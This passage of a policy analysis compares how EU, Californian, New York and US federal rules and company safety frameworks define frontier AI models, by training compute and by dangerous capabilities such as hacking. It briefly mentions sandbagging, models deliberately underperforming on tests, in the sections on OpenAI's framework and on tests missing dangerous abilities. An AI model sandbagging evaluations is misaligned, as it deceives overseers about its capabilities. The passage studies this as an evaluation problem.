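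The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP if it concludes that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a scientific panel raises an alert. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include benchmark results and the number of business users. A coding model below that threshold could plausibly qualify if it topped the rankings and sold widely, so this provision comes closer than any other in the three laws to recognising a lead in coding.

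According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of all general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on how people use AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

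An internal Commission note listed a review of the 10²⁵ threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

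### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York rewrote its law to follow California's, so the two laws' definitions are nearly identical.

Under both laws, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a chess program wouldn't count, however much compute its training took.

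The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have been enough.

Unlike the EU, the two states don't exempt a model above the threshold if its developer shows that it is mediocre. Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that they also can't designate a capable model below the threshold. Their definition is therefore more predictable than the EU's but less closely tied to what a model can do.

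A company's duties also depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
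| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and share the costs of oversight | No | In New York only |

New York normally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states set a 24-hour limit when danger is imminent. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, these penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but don't face these penalties for violating them.

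President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10²⁶ figure before the state laws did. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could cover a narrow model because of its subject, which neither state law does. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

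### A coding specialist under each law

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a general-purpose base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights for anyone to use. A Californian company trains it further on code, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and sells the result as a coding agent in Europe and the United States. The two stages add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Californian company had $600 million in revenue last year.

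In the EU, the Chinese lab must meet all the systemic-risk duties, because its base model used six times the compute at which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk. Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For the base model, a third is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the coding company used more than twice that, so it becomes a provider. Because the base model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

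The company must therefore notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only its changes and the data it added. It could contest the presumption by arguing that its model excels at coding but is far behind in other areas. That argument might fail, since the model's total compute is 11 times the threshold and nobody knows how the Commission would treat a model that matches the most advanced ones in a single domain.

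The Chinese lab has no obligations under the state laws because its own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The coding company's status under those laws is unclear.

The first concerns whose compute counts. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, since the law adds later training to the original run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, and the coding company used only half that much itself. If the Chinese lab's compute also counts toward the company's total, the company is a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework. If only its own compute counts, the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has duties under the law.

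The narrower reading seems to fit the words slightly better. The definition already requires the person to have trained a frontier model, or started to, so the extra condition about compute would add little if the base model's compute counted too. But the result is odd for a law meant to cover the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, but that doesn't settle whether a company that trains such a model further is one.

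It is also unclear whether the coding agent is still a foundation model. Its base was "designed for generality of output", but the company designed the finished product for programming. If a court judged the finished product rather than the base, even a specialized model trained with 10²⁷ operations might fall outside both laws. But a court could also decide that a model that writes software for any purpose has general output.

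Changing the invented figures changes the answers:

| Base compute | Added by coding company | Total | New provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | No, below one third | No |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, with systemic risk | Unclear |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes, with systemic risk | Yes, if it is still a foundation model |
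| 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | No |

In the last row, the coding company adds 31% to the base model's compute, which is just below one third but takes the total above 10²⁵. Under the one-third rule of thumb, the company isn't a provider, even though the model has crossed the line at which the presumption applies. The Commission's guidance on systemic risk in modified models doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the base model already carried systemic risk. The Commission could still hold the company responsible, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly.

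A company that modifies a model can also take on more duties if the base model's training compute is kept secret. If the coding company in the first row couldn't find or estimate that figure, the Commission would set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company would then be a provider, although it wouldn't have been if the Chinese lab had published the figure.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission thought that few modifications might reach the threshold of one third of the base model's training compute. Cursor's figures imply that its own training of Composer 2.5 used more than five times as much compute as the base model's training. If the figures are right, Composer 2.5 would easily exceed that threshold.

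### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, but they can't know a model's benchmark scores until it exists. A lab needs to know early whether it must prepare a safety framework or notify a regulator. The European Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable measure currently available.

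SB 53 contains a similar rationale. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they keep covering models at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the makers of closed models often keep their compute figures secret.

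The Commission allows developers' own compute estimates an error margin of 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. The margin matters little for models far above or below the threshold.

A law based on benchmarks would be even less stable. If a legal duty had applied to every model within 5 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, it would have stopped applying to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro when the index changed in October 2026, even though the model hadn't changed. Developers could also make their models score badly on purpose to avoid regulation. A compute threshold is harder to avoid because it is hard to train a large model without using much compute.

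### What a compute threshold misses

Compute measures what goes into training a model, and developers get more ability from the same amount each year. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design and training were about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. If a certain level of ability took 2 × 10²⁶ operations with the older methods, it would take 8 × 10²⁵ with the newer ones. Only the model trained with the older methods would count as a frontier model in California, even if nobody could tell the two apart in use.

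All three laws count the compute used in post-training, but a moderate amount of it can change a model a great deal. Cognition's SWE-2 Flash scores far higher on FrontierCode 2.0 than the small base model it came from, and a regulator who looked only at compute would not see that improvement. The laws leave out the compute a model uses when it answers, which is another source of recent gains.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that the law doesn't count towards its model's total. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. It counts the compute used to generate the training examples, including those the developer discards, unless the examples are publicly accessible. But generating examples usually takes far less compute than training the model that produces them. If the US government is right that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable 5's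 outputs, the compute used to train Fable 5 wouldn't count towards K3's total.

New York originally tried to close this gap. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the first version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The replacement text omits that provision, so a distilled model now counts only if it was itself trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

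The laws can also make the opposite error. If a company uses a lot of compute to train a model that turns out badly, California and New York still classify it as a frontier model. This is probably the less serious mistake, since it mostly leads to unnecessary paperwork, whereas missing a dangerous model could do real harm.

Sexton concludes that definitions should be dynamic and, ideally, based on capability, with the federal government deciding which models qualify. The EU already comes close to this by combining a compute threshold with individual decisions. The Commission can exempt a model that exceeds the threshold but isn't very capable, and include a capable one that falls below it. Companies with models near the threshold can't be sure in advance how the Commission will decide, and this uncertainty is considerable for a model that specializes in coding.

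### Thresholds tied to the largest model

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the number will rise. They projected that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

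| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% range | 103–306 | 45–148 |

If the median forecast is right, the American states' threshold will cover more models at the end of 2028 than the EU's stricter threshold did in 2025. Many of them will be well behind the leaders by then. Sexton cites a longer-range projection from Epoch AI of 357 models above 10²⁵ and 239 above 10²⁶ by 2030.

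Kumar and Manning compare these fixed thresholds with one that moves. If the law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90% range: 6 to 35), which a regulator with a small staff could plan for.

A moving line is also closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", because it compares models with one another. Training compute has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in about 17 to 20 months. A factor of ten is therefore a somewhat more generous margin than the 12 months in the Frontier Model Forum's membership rule, though it measures compute rather than capability.

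The drawback is that a company's status would depend on the size of its rivals' training runs. Suppose the largest run so far used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 8 × 10²⁵. The coding specialist, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is covered. If another company then completes a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶, and a new model like the specialist is exempt even though it is no less dangerous. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret.

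Lawmakers can get some of the same benefit by updating a fixed threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without new legislation. California holds a yearly review, but its legislature would have to act on the recommendations.

These forecasts only approximate how many models each law will cover. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out some lesser-known ones, and they didn't count modified versions. On the other hand, some of the models they counted may never be available in Europe or the United States.

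### Whether the laws reach foreign developers

The EU's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. A company from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there before doing so. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee exemption. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a service for other people.

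A foreign lab can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If a company builds that lab's model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The coding company in the example would then be responsible for the Chinese base model as well as its own changes.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate foreign developers' models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the limit for any company with turnover below €500 million. These powers should work well against a company that sells access to its model in Europe. They work less well against open weights, because even if the Commission orders a recall, it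 can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The unit that evaluates models also had only 36 staff when enforcement began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

SB 53's definitions don't limit frontier developers to companies based in California. The New York State Senate text is more explicit and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a bank in Manhattan runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, the model is arguably operating in New York even if its developer has no office there. Collecting a penalty from that developer would be harder, especially if it had no assets or customers in the United States.

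Whether the state laws apply to Kimi K3 would depend on how much compute went into its training, and the heavier duties would also depend on Moonshot's revenue. The model's first place in front-end coding and how many months it trailed Claude Fable 5 would not matter.

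## Safety rules triggered by one dangerous capability

Some safety rules apply to any model with a specific dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, wherever the model ranks overall. Unlike compute thresholds, which measure how much training a model had, these rules depend on what the model can do. AI companies have written such rules for themselves since 2023, and the US government adopted one in 2026. A model that leads in coding falls under these rules only if it also has a dangerous ability.

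### The Bletchley definition

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. They described the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, and also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A model that can only design proteins could therefore be covered. Four months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had left such narrow systems to other laws.

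The same sentence ends with the condition that the AI must match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It isn't clear whether this applies to the narrow systems. If it does, a dangerous protein model that was second-best in its field might not count, which the drafters can't have wanted. The Seoul commitments, six months later, kept the condition and dropped narrow AI. The earlier declaration created no legal duties, so companies had to decide for themselves what counted as dangerous.

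### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra case

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists three areas that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too sudden or too permanent to fix afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

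Some dangers don't yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate research group, along with sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). None of these risks has a threshold yet.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each area it tracks, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A commentary on the April 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a Critical model.

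OpenAI had to work it out in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
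- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, had reached only High.

OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out, from a few days of preliminary test results and the opinions of experts, that Astra could do these things. It didn't claim that Astra could do them. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Anthropic had used the same standard in May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

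None of this kept GPT-6 Astra off the market for long, and it was on the Artificial Analysis index by early September. For OpenAI, a model that reaches a threshold can still be developed and sold, but under different conditions.

### Google DeepMind's warning levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company has to make a case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

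Google also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it hadn't reached the critical level. This margin is useful because a model can improve between tests, for example when someone builds a better harness for it.

The companies don't track the same dangers. A very manipulative model could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, which deals with persuasion outside its framework. Each framework also covers only its own company's models, and that company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though it wants to sell the model.

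### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version in February and had updated it to version 3.4 by July. The areas its thresholds cover include biological and chemical weapons and the acceleration of AI research. The 2025 version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although it named them as an area to investigate. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports and has outside reviewers examine some of them.

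A model, or a company's whole research programme, meets the AI research threshold if the acceleration is either observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Applying safety rules when a capability is expected gives a company time to prepare, which is the purpose of a threshold. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check because there is no test result to reproduce. METR's assessment, published five days earlier, gives Anthropic's statement some independent support. However, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance already in use, while Anthropic avoided basing its conclusion on current models. Anthropic also has mixed incentives in a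 securities filing, because it must warn investors of risks but benefits from appearing to have fast-improving products.

The statement doesn't show whether any particular Claude model is frontier. Anthropic could meet the threshold because of a model it hasn't built yet, and no released model has to rank first at anything.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US rule comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates models after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention any other ability in connection with the threshold, so on its face a model's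 results in maths, science or ordinary coding don't count.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify. If the model would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

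NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than the training compute used in President Biden's 2023 order. This seems right in principle, since measuring hacking ability makes more sense than counting arithmetic operations if the worry is cyberattacks. But the benefit depends on a good benchmark and a sensible threshold, and outsiders can't judge either. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that President Trump's order doesn't explain which factors will determine coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order may also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

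The agencies finished the framework in early August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This differs from the test in the order, since a dangerous ability alone no longer seems to be enough for a model to be covered.

Suppose Model B is closed and its coding skill makes it excellent at hacking. It qualifies if "state-of-the-art" refers to cyber capabilities, but not if the phrase refers to overall capability. In the second case, the framework is a version of the overall test that also requires the model to be dangerous. Axios' sources said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. They also expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

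The exclusion of open models is an even larger gap. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. One reply is that a voluntary review could never have covered them. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." That explains why Chinese models are missing, but not why American open-weight models are. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that the administration was considering adding open models.

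### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. This was the government's strongest action that year, and it didn't use the order's benchmark. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to pull both models from the market. This was probably because a company can't easily check the nationality of every user.

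The benchmark and threshold weren't due until 1 August, so the department could not have used the finished process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", though it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

The legal basis is also in doubt. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that these rules don't fit chatbot access well, because under the department's own interpretation, a user's potential access to outputs that don't yet exist isn't a release of technology. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

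Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that only organisations the government had vetted got access, and that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, and the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

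### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He makes the case in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the think tank where he works. No law requires approval, but a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market will want approval anyway. OpenAI then accepted a limited release that it didn't want and waited 12 days for permission to go further.

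The argument is persuasive about June and July, though it is based on two companies, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without the threat. People with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes its writer's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He mainly objects that one president can decide which models reach the public without published criteria or clear limits, and could use that power to punish a company he dislikes. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label it a supply chain risk.

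Conner describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which is nearly the Seoul definition. This description fits Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, which were at or near the top overall. But the order itself doesn't require a high overall rank. The models the government restricted were both highly ranked and good at hacking, so their treatment doesn't show whether rank or hacking ability mattered.

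### What the US government has not disclosed

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the cyber benchmark, and that the threshold is also classified, though officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't classify the voluntary framework, but the White House chose not to publish it.

The public therefore doesn't know which tasks are in the benchmark, what score makes a model "covered" or which models have passed it. The government also hasn't published the list of trusted partners or said whether foreign governments can be on it. Some developers didn't seem to know much more. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

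Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the US AI evaluation framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of substance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

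Public test results may also have become scarcer. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a claim that the administration told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department, apparently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on leading models. CAISI still published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction didn't cover all of its reports.

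Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret may be reasonable, because developers could train for published tasks and attackers could learn from them which methods work. These risks don't justify withholding the definition of a covered model, because companies need it to tell whether the rules apply to them.

### Coding leaders and narrow biology models

The table applies the tests to four invented models. The danger-based column assumes a rule that covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons and includes narrow systems, as the Bletchley definition does.

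| Model | Overall test | Single-domain test | Danger-based rule | US framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model that leads in web design but is poor at hacking and mediocre elsewhere | No | Yes, if web design is important enough | No | Probably not |
| Closed Model B, if it is also excellent at hacking | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "state-of-the-art" |
| Open-weight model 18 months behind that could help a novice make a known pathogen | No | No | Yes | No |
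| Narrow biology model that can design a dangerous virus | No | Only if biology counts | Yes | No, if the benchmark covers only cyber |

Kimi K3 is the closest real example of the first row. A rule with its threshold set at the hacking ability of the leading American models would not have covered it, but a lower threshold might have.

Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, shows why a rule might cover narrow biology models. It can't write an essay or fix a program, so no general index would put it near the frontier. But its developers worried about misuse, so they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A danger-based rule would require testing whether such a precaution had worked, regardless of the model's coding ability.

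The rules of 2026 would mostly not cover a narrow biology model. The company frameworks don't bind a research institute that builds one, and the federal benchmark measures cyber capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes separate thresholds for specific risks, which would cover such a model if somebody enforced them.

### When tests miss a dangerous ability

A rule triggered by a dangerous capability is only as reliable as the tests for that capability, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. It would fail 41 attempts in a row about 44% of the time, so a tester could easily conclude that it was harmless. An attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. A better harness or a larger token budget can also reveal abilities that the first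 round of tests missed.

OpenAI's criteria require a tracked danger to be measurable, so a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, however severe it might be. A model that underperforms on purpose would also make test results unreliable, even in areas that can be measured well.

Companies reply that they don't wait for proof. Google DeepMind's alert levels leave a margin for error, OpenAI acted on Astra because it couldn't rule the danger out, and Anthropic's threshold includes expected abilities. This is a good answer to the risk of acting too late, but it means a company can apply the strictest rules to a model because of its own uncertainty. A thoroughly tested model could then face lighter rules than an equally capable but poorly tested one. That drawback seems acceptable for severe risks, since better testing can remove it later.

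### How far coding and hacking overlap

Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI reported Astra's advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. If the two abilities always rose together, a cybersecurity threshold would in effect measure coding ability, and almost every coding leader would eventually trigger it.

K3's results suggest that a model can lead in coding without being equally strong at hacking, at least when the coding lead is in web design. The two skills probably overlap more in work on large, complicated programs, where a model has to understand code it didn't write and find subtle mistakes in it. A regulator should therefore treat a lead in that kind of coding as a reason to test for hacking, not as a substitute for the test.

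A model that leads in coding could also cross a threshold without being good at hacking. OpenAI's April 2025 framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could come close to that mainly by writing research code well. A lead in coding is more directly relevant to AI research than to any other danger the companies track, and the federal order doesn't mention AI research.

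### Refusals and inability

A tester who counts a safeguarded model's refusals as failures could rate a highly dangerous model below the threshold. This error matters most when the safeguards might later fail or the developer publishes the weights.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by testing a version without safeguards, as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did with the leading American models. They can then judge separately whether the public version's safeguards are good enough. For example, the Brennan Center describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. If the two have the same underlying abilities, they belong on the same side of a capability threshold, even though one may be much safer to sell.

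This method requires the developer's cooperation, and it works less well if the developer has deliberately limited the model's dangerous abilities, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. For an open-weight model, a tester would have to find out before release whether further training could restore those abilities.
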